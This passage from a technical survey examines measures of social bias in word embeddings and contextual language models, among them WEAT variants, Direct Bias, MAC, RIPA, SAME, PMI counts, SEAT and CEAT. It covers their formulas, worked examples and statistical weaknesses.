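Eight of the ten tests had significantly higher scores than random words did. The two exceptions were the tests on gender and academic subjects. Science and arts words scored 0.78 (p = 0.28). Mathematics and arts words scored 0.69 (p > 0.99), so random dictionary words separated mathematics from arts more strongly than gendered words did.

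The spread of effect sizes from random attribute words casts doubt on the original p-value for mathematics and arts. If the sixteen target words were interchangeable, as the permutation test assumes, these effect sizes would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, but the actual figure was above 0.69. Mathematics words resemble one another, as do arts words, so the two lists differ in how close they are to almost any other words. A significant result may show only that the lists are about different subjects. The random-word control in SD-WEAT detects this problem and would be just as useful with ordinary WEAT.

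SD-WEAT's main score has no direction, which is a serious drawback. It doesn't show whether male names are closer to careers or to families. A random split may also put "man" and "girl" against "woman" and "boy", so the score partly reflects differences unrelated to gender.

Gray and colleagues also call their measure, SD-WEAT, more reliable than WEAT. They trained nine models with each of four embedding methods, on small samples of Wikipedia, and found that SD-WEAT scores varied less between models than WEAT scores. This is weak evidence, since a summary of 100 results will usually vary less than a single result, whether or not it measures bias well.

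### ML-EAT

An effect size of 1.21 for young and old people's names could mean either that young names are close to pleasant words and old names to unpleasant ones, or that both are close to pleasant words but young names are closer. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) distinguishes these cases by reporting results at three levels.

Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT. Level 2 takes one target list T at a time and measures whether it is closer to attribute list A or B. It first averages the cosines between each attribute word x and all the words in T, which gives u(x), and then calculates

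$$d_T=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}u(a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}u(b)}{\operatorname{std-dev}_{x\in A\cup B}u(x)}$$

The p-value at this level comes from reshuffling the attribute words, which WEAT does not do. Level 3 reports the four average cosines and their standard deviations.

The table shows the first two levels for four of the original tests on GloVe vectors. Asterisks mark significant results. In the last two columns, a positive number means the list is closer to the first attribute.

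| Target words | Attribute words | Level 1 | First target list | Second target list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female words | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 |

Both young and old names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. In the career test, the large effect comes mostly from female names, whose average cosine is 0.23 with family words and 0.09 with career words. Male names average 0.16 with family words and 0.18 with career words, so "men are linked with careers and women with families" describes the result poorly. The two target lists were significantly linked to opposite attributes in only two of the ten original tests, the one comparing flowers with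 insects and the one comparing musical instruments with weapons.

Some differences in average cosine are small. Mathematics words have an average cosine of 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words, while arts words average 0.23 and 0.24, respectively. The combined difference of about 0.02 produces an effect size above 1.

The largest of the three tests on names and race gave an effect size of 1.40, even though African American names were close to neither pleasant nor unpleasant words, with average cosines of −0.01 and 0.00. European American names were closer to both, at 0.12 and 0.09. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that the training text contained too little about people with the African American names, and that more representative text might reduce the measured bias better than removing offensive passages would.

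Level 2 has low statistical power. With eight words in each attribute list, an effect size has to reach about 0.8 to be significant in a one-sided test, so the 0.31 for male names is compatible with a real link to careers. The same caution applies to Wolfe and colleagues' study of books from different decades, where the effect size for mathematics, arts and gender rose from 0.07 around 1960 to 1.25 in the 1990s. They argue that the pattern did not change, because neither target list had a significant association in either period, but non-significant results in both periods do not show that the associations stayed the same.

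### The choice of words

Both methods still require researchers to choose words. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 frequently cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers took lists from earlier work on bias and six borrowed them from the social sciences, while others used census data, crowd workers or the researchers' own judgement. Some lists contained stereotypes themselves. One for "domestic work" included "mom", and one of unpleasant words included "divorce", "poverty" and "jail", which are social circumstances that affect some groups more than others.

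Antoniak and Mimno then measured how close several published lists of female words were to unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews. In reviews of romance novels the lists gave similar answers. In reviews of history and biography they varied widely, so a researcher's conclusion about those reviews could depend on whose list of female words they used. A later reproduction study, *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), lists similarity of meaning between the words as another source of instability, alongside their selection and order. (Order matters only for measures that match words in pairs, which WEAT does not.)

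One remedy is to treat every list as a sample from a longer list that the researcher could have used. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) did this for another cosine-based measure by repeatedly resampling all its word lists. Vectors from Reddit's politics forum had a higher bias score than those from its pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation between samples (p > 0.5). Vectors from the programming forum scored higher than those from the politics forum, and that difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The same approach would work for WEAT and would include the attribute words, which the permutation test leaves out.

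Resampling words still treats each vector as exact. A rare word's vector is uncertain because it depends on few occurrences, as the influence of "astronomy" and "hers" on the newspaper scores showed. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) estimates this uncertainty from how poorly a GloVe vector fits the word's co-occurrence counts. Researchers can then draw many plausible versions of each vector and recalculate the effect size each time.

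In American texts from 1900 to 1999, the career test had a larger effect size than the mathematics and arts test or the science and arts test. When Vallebueno and colleagues accounted for uncertainty in the word vectors, the difference remained significant for mathematics and arts (p < 0.001) but not for science and arts (p = 0.11). Their method also lets researchers keep rare words, which studies of surnames often drop. In these texts, the most common Asian surnames gave a higher score for anti-Asian bias than the full list, probably because they included the names of famous people such as Mao.

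### Running many tests

Each additional test is another chance of a false positive. If a researcher tries 20 independent sets of words where no association exists, the probability that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 64 per cent.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 for the ten original WEATs. Using the p-values that Gray and colleagues report for GloVe, the mathematics and arts test fails with a p-value of 0.02, and two others are right at the threshold. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first failure. All ten tests pass under this method. The number of tests in the original paper is therefore not a good reason to dismiss its results, although Holm's correction doesn't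 fix p-values that are too low because the target words resemble one another.

No correction for multiple testing can rule out a p-value of zero, because zero is below every threshold. Phipson and Smyth describe a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero and remain significant after correction. An automated search through thousands of word lists for biased associations would have the same problem.

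A correction for multiple testing also has to include every test the researcher ran. If a researcher tries several lists of career words and publishes only the one that produced a low p-value, readers can't tell from the WEAT output that there were others.

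## Other distance and projection measures for word vectors

WEAT's effect size depends only on the difference between two lists of target words. If every occupation lies closer to male words than to female ones, the part shared by both lists cancels out and the effect size can be zero. Several other measures need only one list of target words, which they compare with a direction in the vector space, the average vector of a group, or plain counts from the text.

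### Projection on a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) proposed one of the first such measures, Direct Bias, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* The title comes from word2vec vectors trained on news, in which the vector from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the vector from "computer programmer" to "homemaker".

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction that runs from male to female. A single pair is unreliable, partly because a word like "man" has several meanings, so Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs. They took the first principal component of the ten differences, which is the direction that accounts for the most variation among them. If g is this gender direction and N is a list of words that ought to be neutral, then

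$$\text{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|^c$$

A word at right angles to the gender direction contributes 0. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the result is the average of the absolute cosines, while with c = 0, a word with any nonzero gender component counts as fully biased.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found a Direct Bias of 0.08 (with c = 1) across 327 occupations and concluded that many occupations have a substantial gender component. They gave no baseline, but a random vector in 300 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.046 with any fixed direction, so 0.08 is less than twice the value expected by chance. The projections of individual occupations are better evidence. "Nurse" and "librarian" were among the most female, "skipper" and "architect" were among the most male, and the projections correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings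 of how stereotyped each occupation is.

Taking the absolute value removes the direction of the bias, so a list of words that all lean male can get the same score as a list in which half lean male and half lean female.

The principal component can also miss the difference between the groups. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) constructed a case like this in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*. Two female words have the vectors (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their male counterparts have (1, −2) and (1, 2). The groups differ only horizontally, but the differences within the pairs are mostly vertical, so the principal component is vertical. Direct Bias is therefore 1, its maximum, for a word with the vector (0, 1), which is equally similar to both groups on average, and 0 for a word with the vector (1, 0), which is as biased as possible.

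*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* computed the principal component for 25 gender pairs in BERT and found that it mostly reflected two unusual pairs. Leaving out those two made the component match the remaining pairs much better.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also wanted to measure bias between two neutral words, such as "receptionist" and "softball". Their indirect bias is the share of the similarity that disappears when the gender component is removed:

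$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

Here w and v have length 1, w · v is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and w⊥ is w with its gender component removed. Gender accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "softball" and "receptionist", but for almost none of the similarity between "softball" and "pitcher".

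### Distance to the average of a group

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, averaged the vectors of each group's words and measured the ordinary straight-line distance from each target word to the two averages:

$$\text{relative norm distance}=\sum_{m\in M}\left(\|m-v_1\|-\|m-v_2\|\right)$$

M contains the target words, and v₁ and v₂ are the group averages. A positive result means the target words are closer to the second group. Using cosine similarity instead makes little difference, since the two versions had correlations above 0.95 in most cases Garg and colleagues checked.

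"Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes" applied relative norm distance to vectors trained on American text from each decade of the twentieth century and compared the results with the census. In present-day news vectors, the scores for occupations accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in women's share of the jobs (on a logarithmic scale). Occupations with equal numbers of men and women had scores near zero, and a score of −0.05 corresponded to about 12 per cent women in any decade. This consistent relationship between scores and percentages is stronger evidence than the correlations from WEFAT, which would be the same if every score were shifted or stretched.

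The scores followed stereotypes even more closely than they followed employment. When Garg and colleagues used both census figures and crowd workers' stereotype ratings to predict the scores, only the ratings remained significant. The measure also showed changes in how writers described ethnic groups. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames, relative to White ones, included "barbaric" and "cruel" in 1910 and "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990.

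Averaging can introduce bias. The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1, and it gets shorter the more the vectors differ. If one group's average has length 0.8 and the other's has length 0.5, a word vector of length 1 at right angles to both lies √(1 + 0.8²) ≈ 1.28 from the first and √(1 + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 from the second, so the word appears closer to the more varied group. Rescaling both averages to length 1 solves this. Garg and colleagues found that the variation within each group stayed fairly steady over the century, which supports the trends they report but not a comparison between a varied group and a uniform one.

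For three groups, the measure compares a word's distance to one group with its average distance to the other two. A word can therefore rank highly for more than one group, as "mason" did for both White and Hispanic surnames.

### Mean average cosine distance

Researchers often use another measure, MAC, when there are more than two groups, such as several religions. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) introduced it under the name "mean average cosine similarity", although it averages cosine distances:

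$$\text{MAC}(T,\mathcal{A})=\frac{1}{|T|\,|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{A_j\in\mathcal{A}}\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A_j}\left(1-\cos(t,a)\right)$$

T contains words for all the groups, such as "muslim" and "jew", and each list A_j contains the words of one group's stereotype. The paper treats a score closer to 1 as less biased, because the vectors of unrelated words should be at right angles.

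Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out that the calculation ignores which stereotype belongs to which group. Suppose there are two religions, and the table gives the average distance from their words to each kind of stereotype (the numbers are invented):

| Vectors | Distance to own stereotype | Distance to the other group's stereotype | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Reversed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
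| No difference | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

MAC is the same for all three sets of vectors, even though the first links each religion with its own stereotype, the second links each with the other's stereotype, and the third links both religions equally with both stereotypes. WEAT avoids this problem by subtracting one average from another instead of adding them all together, as MAC does.

A method for removing bias can therefore improve MAC just by moving all the words apart. In the Reddit vectors, one such method raised MAC for religion from 0.859 to 0.934. Religious words had moved away from the stereotype words in general, but the link between any particular religion and its own stereotype may not have weakened. Schröder and colleagues advise against using MAC at all. Researchers kept using it after these criticisms, and *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024) chose it as the main measure for a new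 method of removing bias, on the grounds that it extends WEAT to several groups.

### Word frequency and the relational inner product

Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that cosine-based measures can show a bias for a word that is neutral in the training text if the attribute words differ in frequency.

The proof relies on the fact that word2vec and GloVe produce vectors whose inner products approximate a statistic of how often words occur together. Suppose that "lamp" has the same statistic with "she" as with "he", and that the vectors reproduce these statistics exactly. The inner product of "lamp" and "she" then equals that of "lamp" and "he". To get the cosines, we divide these equal inner products by the length of "lamp" and by the length of "she" or "he". But the squared length of a word's vector is roughly a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. So if "he" and "she"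 are not equally common, the two cosines will differ, unless both inner products are zero.

For example, let "she" be (5, 12), "he" be (−9, 12) and "lamp" be (0, 1). "Lamp" has an inner product of 12 with both "she" and "he". The lengths of "she" and "he" are 13 and 15, so their cosines with "lamp" are 12/13 = 0.92 and 12/15 = 0.80, and "lamp" appears to be a female word when measured by cosine.

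Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore propose the relational inner product association (RIPA), which does not rescale the vectors. For a single pair of words x and y, it is

$$\text{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{\|x-y\|}$$

With several word pairs, RIPA replaces the fraction with the first principal component of the pairs' differences. RIPA resembles the projection in Direct Bias but keeps the sign and uses the word vectors at their original lengths. In the example, "she" minus "he" is (14, 0), so the RIPA of "lamp" is 0.

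The table applies four measures to "lamp" and to "nurse", which has the vector (1, 0). The first three measures use vectors rescaled to length 1. A positive relative distance or RIPA value means that the word is closer to "she".

| Word | Direct Bias | Relative distance | MAC | RIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 |
| nurse | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Value for no bias | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

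Direct Bias, relative distance and RIPA all score "nurse" as more biased than "lamp", but only RIPA scores "lamp" as neutral. MAC scores "lamp" as more biased. "Lamp" is close to both pronouns, so its average distance is far from 1, while "nurse" is fairly close to "she" and very far from "he", so its average distance is almost 1.

RIPA also has an interpretation in terms of the text. If word2vec's vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly, then

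$$\text{RIPA}(w)=k\,\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x, and k depends on the pair but not on w. Ethayarajh and colleagues used this to compare the gender association in Wikipedia's text with the one in vectors trained on it. For "nurse", it grew from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors (negative values are female). The average strength for 68 stereotyped words rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while for 200 randomly chosen neutral words it hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.119. The comparison relies on estimated constants, but those apply equally to all words, so they can't explain why only some words became more gendered. The researchers' explanation is that words also move closer together when they share neighbours, even if they rarely appear side by side.

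RIPA has no significance test, because the vectors don't record how many co-occurrences an association is based on. Schröder and colleagues also question whether a vector's length matters for fairness. Many applications compare texts by cosine, and if a search engine ranks pages that way, the gap between 0.92 and 0.80 affects its users whatever caused it. This is a good reason to use cosines when studying such a system, but not when studying how a text portrays men and women.

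Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the problem to go unnoticed for gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most collections of text. Pronouns are less balanced, and in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) report that "he" appears 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million times. Using the gender words from WEAT, they found that in pretrained GloVe vectors the 3,000 or so most common words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female.

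Valentini and colleagues tested whether common words lean male because they really have more male associations. They put all the words of Wikipedia in random order, which keeps each word's frequency but removes every association, and trained new vectors on the result. Common words still leaned male in both GloVe and word2vec, even though the shuffled text contained no real bias. For words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, the average measured bias was large compared with the variation among words.

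Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, reduced the frequency of "he" by deleting random sentences containing it until only about 10,000 occurrences remained, while "she" stayed above 3 million. Because the deletions were random, the way the text described men did not change. In the GloVe vectors, however, "war" and "battle" became more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could appear more male than "wrestler". The same kind of distortion affected comparisons of "african" with "european" and of "rich" with "poor". Straight-line distance also depended on frequency, so relative distance does not avoid the problem.

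A ratio of 300 to 1 is much more extreme than the real ratio of about 3 to 1, so the shuffled text is a better guide to the distortion in ordinary studies. In WEAT, the distortion would largely cancel when the two target lists are about equally common, but not when one is much rarer, as could be the case with European American and African American names. These experiments used cosines and straight-line distances, so they don't show how well RIPA avoids the problem in real vectors, which never reproduce the statistics exactly.

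### Two requirements for a bias score

Schröder and colleagues proposed two formal requirements for any score that researchers use to compare amounts of bias:

- **Comparable magnitudes.** For a given number of target words, the highest and lowest possible scores must not depend on the attribute words. Otherwise, a score of 0.3 could be extreme in one model and modest in another.
- **Trustworthiness.** The score must take its "no bias" value when every target word has the same average cosine with each group's words, and only then.

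They proved which measures meet each requirement:

| Measure | Comparable magnitudes | Trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT association score (one word) | No | Yes |
| WEAT effect size | Yes | No |
| Direct Bias | Yes | No |
| MAC | Yes | No |
| SAME | Yes | Yes |

The association score fails the first requirement because its maximum is the distance between the average vectors of the two attribute lists, which varies between models. *Semantic Properties* reports distances from 0.198 to 5.206 for ten language models. Averages of vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so the larger figure must come from vectors that were not rescaled to length 1. The range therefore overstates the problem for cosines.

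The effect size fails the second requirement because biases can cancel. If each target list has two words, with association scores of 0.3 and −0.1, the effect size is 0, although all four words are biased.

SAME, short for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings, is Schröder and colleagues' own measure. It divides a word's association score by the distance that limits it:

$$b(w)=\frac{s(w)}{\|\hat a-\hat b\|}=\cos(w,\hat a-\hat b)$$

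Here â and b̂ are the average vectors of the two attribute lists, after rescaling each word's vector to length 1. The score for a list of target words is the mean absolute value of b(w). This is Direct Bias with c = 1, except that the direction is the difference between two averages instead of a principal component.

Schröder and colleagues add two scores, skew and stereotype. Skew is the mean of the signed b(w) values and shows whether the words lean towards one group overall. Stereotype is based on the standard deviation of b(w) and shows whether some words lean further towards a group than other words do. If all occupations lean equally towards men, skew is high and stereotype is zero.

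For more than two groups, SAME adds up the word's components along the directions from one group to each of the others, removing each component from the word before measuring the next. The paper states that this version also has comparable magnitudes, but the formula doesn't support that. With three groups, the maximum is √(1 + sin²θ), where θ is the angle between the two directions, so it varies with the attribute words.

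To test the measures, the researchers trained 330 versions of BERT on sentences that linked 258 occupations with "he" or "she" in known proportions. For individual occupations, SAME and the WEAT association score each accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in those proportions on average, because the two differ only by a constant factor within a model. Direct Bias accounted for about 10 per cent and MAC for almost none. Even the best cosine measures therefore missed much of the bias the researchers had introduced, and their performance varied widely between models.

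A measure can meet both requirements and still have the frequency problem, because both define bias in terms of cosines. The SAME score for "lamp" is 0.12, equal to its Direct Bias, even though "lamp" occurs equally often with "she" and "he" once their frequencies are taken into account.

### Counting co-occurrences

It is possible to skip the vectors and count how often words appear near each other. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, based such a measure on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. The difference between a word's PMI with female words A and its PMI with male words B simplifies to

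$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}(w)=\log\frac{p(w\mid A)}{p(w\mid B)}$$

This score is easier to interpret than a cosine because its exponential is a ratio of probabilities. In Wikipedia, "nurse" has a score of 1.316, so it is e^1.316 = 3.73 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male word.

The score also has a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the counts. For words that make up a small share of the contexts, the 95 per cent interval is approximately

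$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_A}+\frac{1}{f_B}}$$

where f_A and f_B are the numbers of times the word appears near female and male words. Suppose a word appears 100 times among 10,000 words near female terms and 50 times among 20,000 words near male terms. The probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0025, so the ratio is 4, with an interval from about 2.8 to 5.6. With a tenth as much text, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from about 1.4 to 11.7.

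PMI scores, which are based on co-occurrence counts, predicted real-world statistics about as well as word vectors did. Across occupations, the correlation with the share of women was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both GloVe and word2vec. Giving less weight to uncertain scores raised the PMI correlation to 0.79.

Most occupations had a significant gender bias according to confidence intervals based on co-occurrence counts, but only two did in a permutation test that reshuffled the gendered words using word2vec vectors. Valentini and colleagues attribute this difference to the low power of permutation tests with short word lists. The tests also differ in that the permutation result depends on which words are labelled male or female, while the confidence interval takes those words as given and reflects only whether there is enough text. The interval also treats every co-occurrence as independent,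 but an article about one nurse may use "she" thirty times, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

PMI did not have the frequency problem in the shuffled Wikipedia. It showed a slight male bias that was about the same for common and rare words. Its main weakness is that it only uses direct co-occurrences. If a text calls nurses "carers", the counts for "nurse" will not include those mentions unless the researcher adds the synonym, whereas the two words would probably have similar vectors. Rare words also have few co-occurrences, which makes their confidence intervals very wide.

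Nearby words need not refer to the same person. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which counts as a link between men and doctors even though "he" is not the doctor. Bolukbasi and colleagues warn that people often mention gender only when it is unexpected, so "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". This is a serious problem when counting such phrases, but less so when counting pronouns and other gendered words in a wider window, where "nurse" was clearly associated with women.

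### What remains without the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the gender direction g to remove bias as well as to measure it. For each word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted its component along g and rescaled the result to length 1. Each of these words is then at right angles to g, so its Direct Bias is zero.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that two methods of removing gender bias from word vectors left most of it in place. The "neutralised" words still clustered by their original gender association, and that association could be recovered from the distances between them. "Nurse" and "receptionist" can both be at right angles to the gender direction and still be close to each other, because they share many other neighbours.

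The zero therefore results from the subtraction and isn't evidence that the method worked. The same is true of indirect bias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues designed to detect links between neutral words. It measures only the part of a similarity that lies along g, so it also becomes zero. WEAT can still detect a difference in such vectors. *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for the Responsibly software library, explains that WEAT compares the direction between the target lists with the direction between the attribute lists, and these can be related in ways that don't involve g.

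Ethayarajh and colleagues offer an explanation for the clusters. They prove that, under certain conditions, subtracting the directions of a set of word pairs makes the vectors equivalent to ones trained on text that is neutral for those pairs. The proof covers only the pairs in the set, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not necessarily remove the one between "policeman" and "policewoman".

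Schröder and colleagues suggest that the clusters may have nothing to do with gender. The words "nurse" and "receptionist" might be close because the jobs involve similar work, a similarity that happens to coincide with a stereotype. The clusters alone can't rule this out. Even so, a system that sorts job applications could use such a cluster as a proxy for gender, and a projection measure would not detect it.

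## Association tests for sentence encoders and context-dependent vectors

Because the vector for "Amy" in BERT and later models depends on the sentence it appears in, a word-level test like WEAT needs a rule for choosing sentences. Researchers have put the words into bland, made-up sentences, had the model fill in a blank, or sampled thousands of real sentences and pooled the results.

### Bland sentences

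*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) for models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. SEAT puts each word from a WEAT list into several templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie", "Adam is there" and "This is evil", then applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors. The templates carry as little meaning as possible, so differences between the vectors should come mostly from the inserted words. The method also works for groups that have no single-word name, such as African Americans.

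The table gives effect sizes for three encoders. The first averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. GPT is the predecessor of GPT-2.

| Test | Input | GloVe average | BERT | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects, pleasantness | Word | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| | Sentence | 1.56 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Race, pleasantness | Word | 1.41 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| | Sentence | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
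| Gender, career, family | Word | 1.81 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| | Sentence | 1.74 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

BERT and GPT score much lower, but the researchers warn against concluding that these models are less biased, because SEAT, like WEAT, can't rule out bias.

The seemingly neutral templates also affect the results. In the GloVe column, each name has the same vector in both rows, but averaging in the template words lowers the effect size for race from 1.41 to 0.52.

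Sentences gave more significant results than single words, even though their effect sizes tended to be smaller. The number of items probably explains much of this. If eight names each appear in five templates, the permutation test treats the sentences as 40 separate items. An effect size of 0.4 has a p-value of about 0.23 with eight items on each side and about 0.04 with 40. But "This is Katie" and "Katie is here" are not independent observations, so the lower p-value is misleading.

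Some results were hard to reconcile. In BERT, the sentence test on mathematics, arts and gender had a p-value of 0.00001, while the very similar test on science, arts and gender had a p-value of 0.14. In GPT, the p-values were 0.89 for the mathematics test and 0.0001 for the science test.

The researchers also used sentences with more content to test whether encoders link women in a male-dominated job with incompetence. For the same kind of names, BERT's effect size was −0.81 with names alone, 0.39 in bland sentences and 1.17 in sentences stating that the person is an engineer. None of the three was significant after correction for multiple tests, but they vary so widely that it is unclear how biased BERT is.

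One possible reason is that a sentence vector mixes the name with the rest of the sentence. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used only the vector of the inserted word. They ran 92 tests, 31 of them on race and 21 on combinations of identities, and found that the models encoded racial bias particularly strongly. They argue that sentence vectors lead researchers to underestimate bias.

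### Filling in a blank

BERT's developers trained it to predict words that they had blanked out of sentences. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* uses these predictions instead of cosines. To measure the link between "programmer" and gender, the researchers first get the probability that BERT assigns to "he" in "(blank) is a programmer". They then blank out "programmer" as well, which gives the probability of "he" in that position when the model has no information about the job. After doing the same for "she", they calculate

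$$b(a)=\log\frac{p(\text{he}\mid a)}{p(\text{he})}-\log\frac{p(\text{she}\mid a)}{p(\text{she})}$$

where a is the attribute word. Suppose that BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.4 and "she" 0.1 when the job is visible, and 0.2 and 0.1 when it is hidden. The visible sentence favours "he" by four to one, but "he" was already twice as likely without the job. The score is log 2 − log 1 = 0.69, which counts only the remaining factor of two.

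The effect size has the same form as WEAT's but contrasts the scores of two lists of attribute words, such as career and family words. The table compares it with WEAT on the same tests. Asterisks mark p-values below 0.01.

| Test | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, BERT | Blank, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects, pleasantness | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| Race, pleasantness | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
| Gender, career, family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
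| Gender, mathematics, arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Gender, science, arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

The researchers conclude that their blank-filling method is more sensitive than WEAT, which found nothing significant in BERT. The difference is partly due to sample size. For race, WEAT found the larger effect, but it tests significance by reshuffling names, and only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. The blank-filling method reshuffles the attribute words, and its lists of pleasant and unpleasant words are much longer. The career test is a fairer comparison because all its lists have eight words, and there the blank-filling method found the larger effect.

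The researchers also scored individual words and found that 88.5 per cent of well-paid job titles were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she". So were 80.0 per cent of positive character traits and 78.9 per cent of negative ones. BERT apparently associates most words in these templates with "he" even after the correction, so a test for a stereotype about prestige should compare the figure for jobs with about 80 per cent, not 50.

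They then looked for a connection between the blank-filling score and a system's behaviour. A system built on BERT had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, or whether it referred to neither. It gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9 per cent for female pronouns and 11.5 per cent for male ones, although "neither" was slightly more often correct for male pronouns in the training data. The system was also more likely to choose "neither" for a female pronoun when the blank-filling score linked the topic with men. The correlation was highly significant but weak, at 0.21.

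The method requires a model that fills in blanks, so it cannot be used with GPT-style models, which only predict the next word. Benchmarks that compare the probabilities of whole sentences do not have this restriction.

### Sampling real sentences

A handful of templates covers few of the ways people use a word. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, instead collected sentences containing the WEAT words from 500 million Reddit comments. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) picks a random sentence for each word, takes the word's vector from that sentence, and calculates the WEAT effect size from these vectors. Even 20 words with two sentences each have 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million, so CEAT samples 10,000 combinations at random instead of testing them all.

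It then pools the 10,000 effect sizes with a random-effects model, which researchers normally use to combine separate studies whose true effects may differ:

$$\text{CES}=\frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

CES is the combined effect size, d_i is the effect size in sample i, and V_i is its estimated variance, which depends largely on the number of words. The remaining term is the variance between samples caused by differences in context. Suppose one sample has an effect size of 0.9 with a variance of 0.2, another has 0.3 with a variance of 0.4, and the between-sample variance is 0.1. The weights are 3.33 and 2, so the combined effect is 0.675, slightly above the simple average of 0.6 because the first sample's estimate is more precise.

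Guo and Caliskan found significant combined effects in every test. ELMo, a context-dependent model from 2018, had the largest effects overall, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The models sometimes differed sharply on the same words. In a test of stereotypes specific to Mexican American women, the combined effect was 1.51 in ELMo and −0.32 in GPT-2.

The distribution of effect sizes is useful because it shows how much a bias depends on context. The p-value is much less useful because the pooling formula treats the 10,000 samples as separate studies, even though they all reuse the same few words. Drawing more samples is therefore enough to lower the p-value. If the two variances add up to 0.5, the standard error (the expected random error in the combined effect) is √(0.5/10,000), or about 0.007, so an effect of 0.014 is significant at the 0.05 level.

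Husse and Spitz (*Mind Your Bias*, 2022) repeated the tests and found significant effects as small as 0.02. The career test effect in GPT-2 fell from 0.34 to 0.03, a difference of dozens of standard errors. They describe their results as only marginally different from the originals and attribute the variation to random sampling of comments. However, a difference this large means that either something else in the set-up changed or the combined effect is far less precise than its p-value implies.

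To test combined identities, Guo and Caliskan also needed words that people associate with groups such as African American women. Their method finds these words from association scores in GloVe, and they report that it was 81.6 per cent accurate, against 14.3 per cent for random identification. The 14.3 per cent equals 14 of the 98 words in the test, apparently the share that were correct answers. If so, a method that rejected every word would have been about 86 per cent accurate.

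### Vectors in a narrow cone

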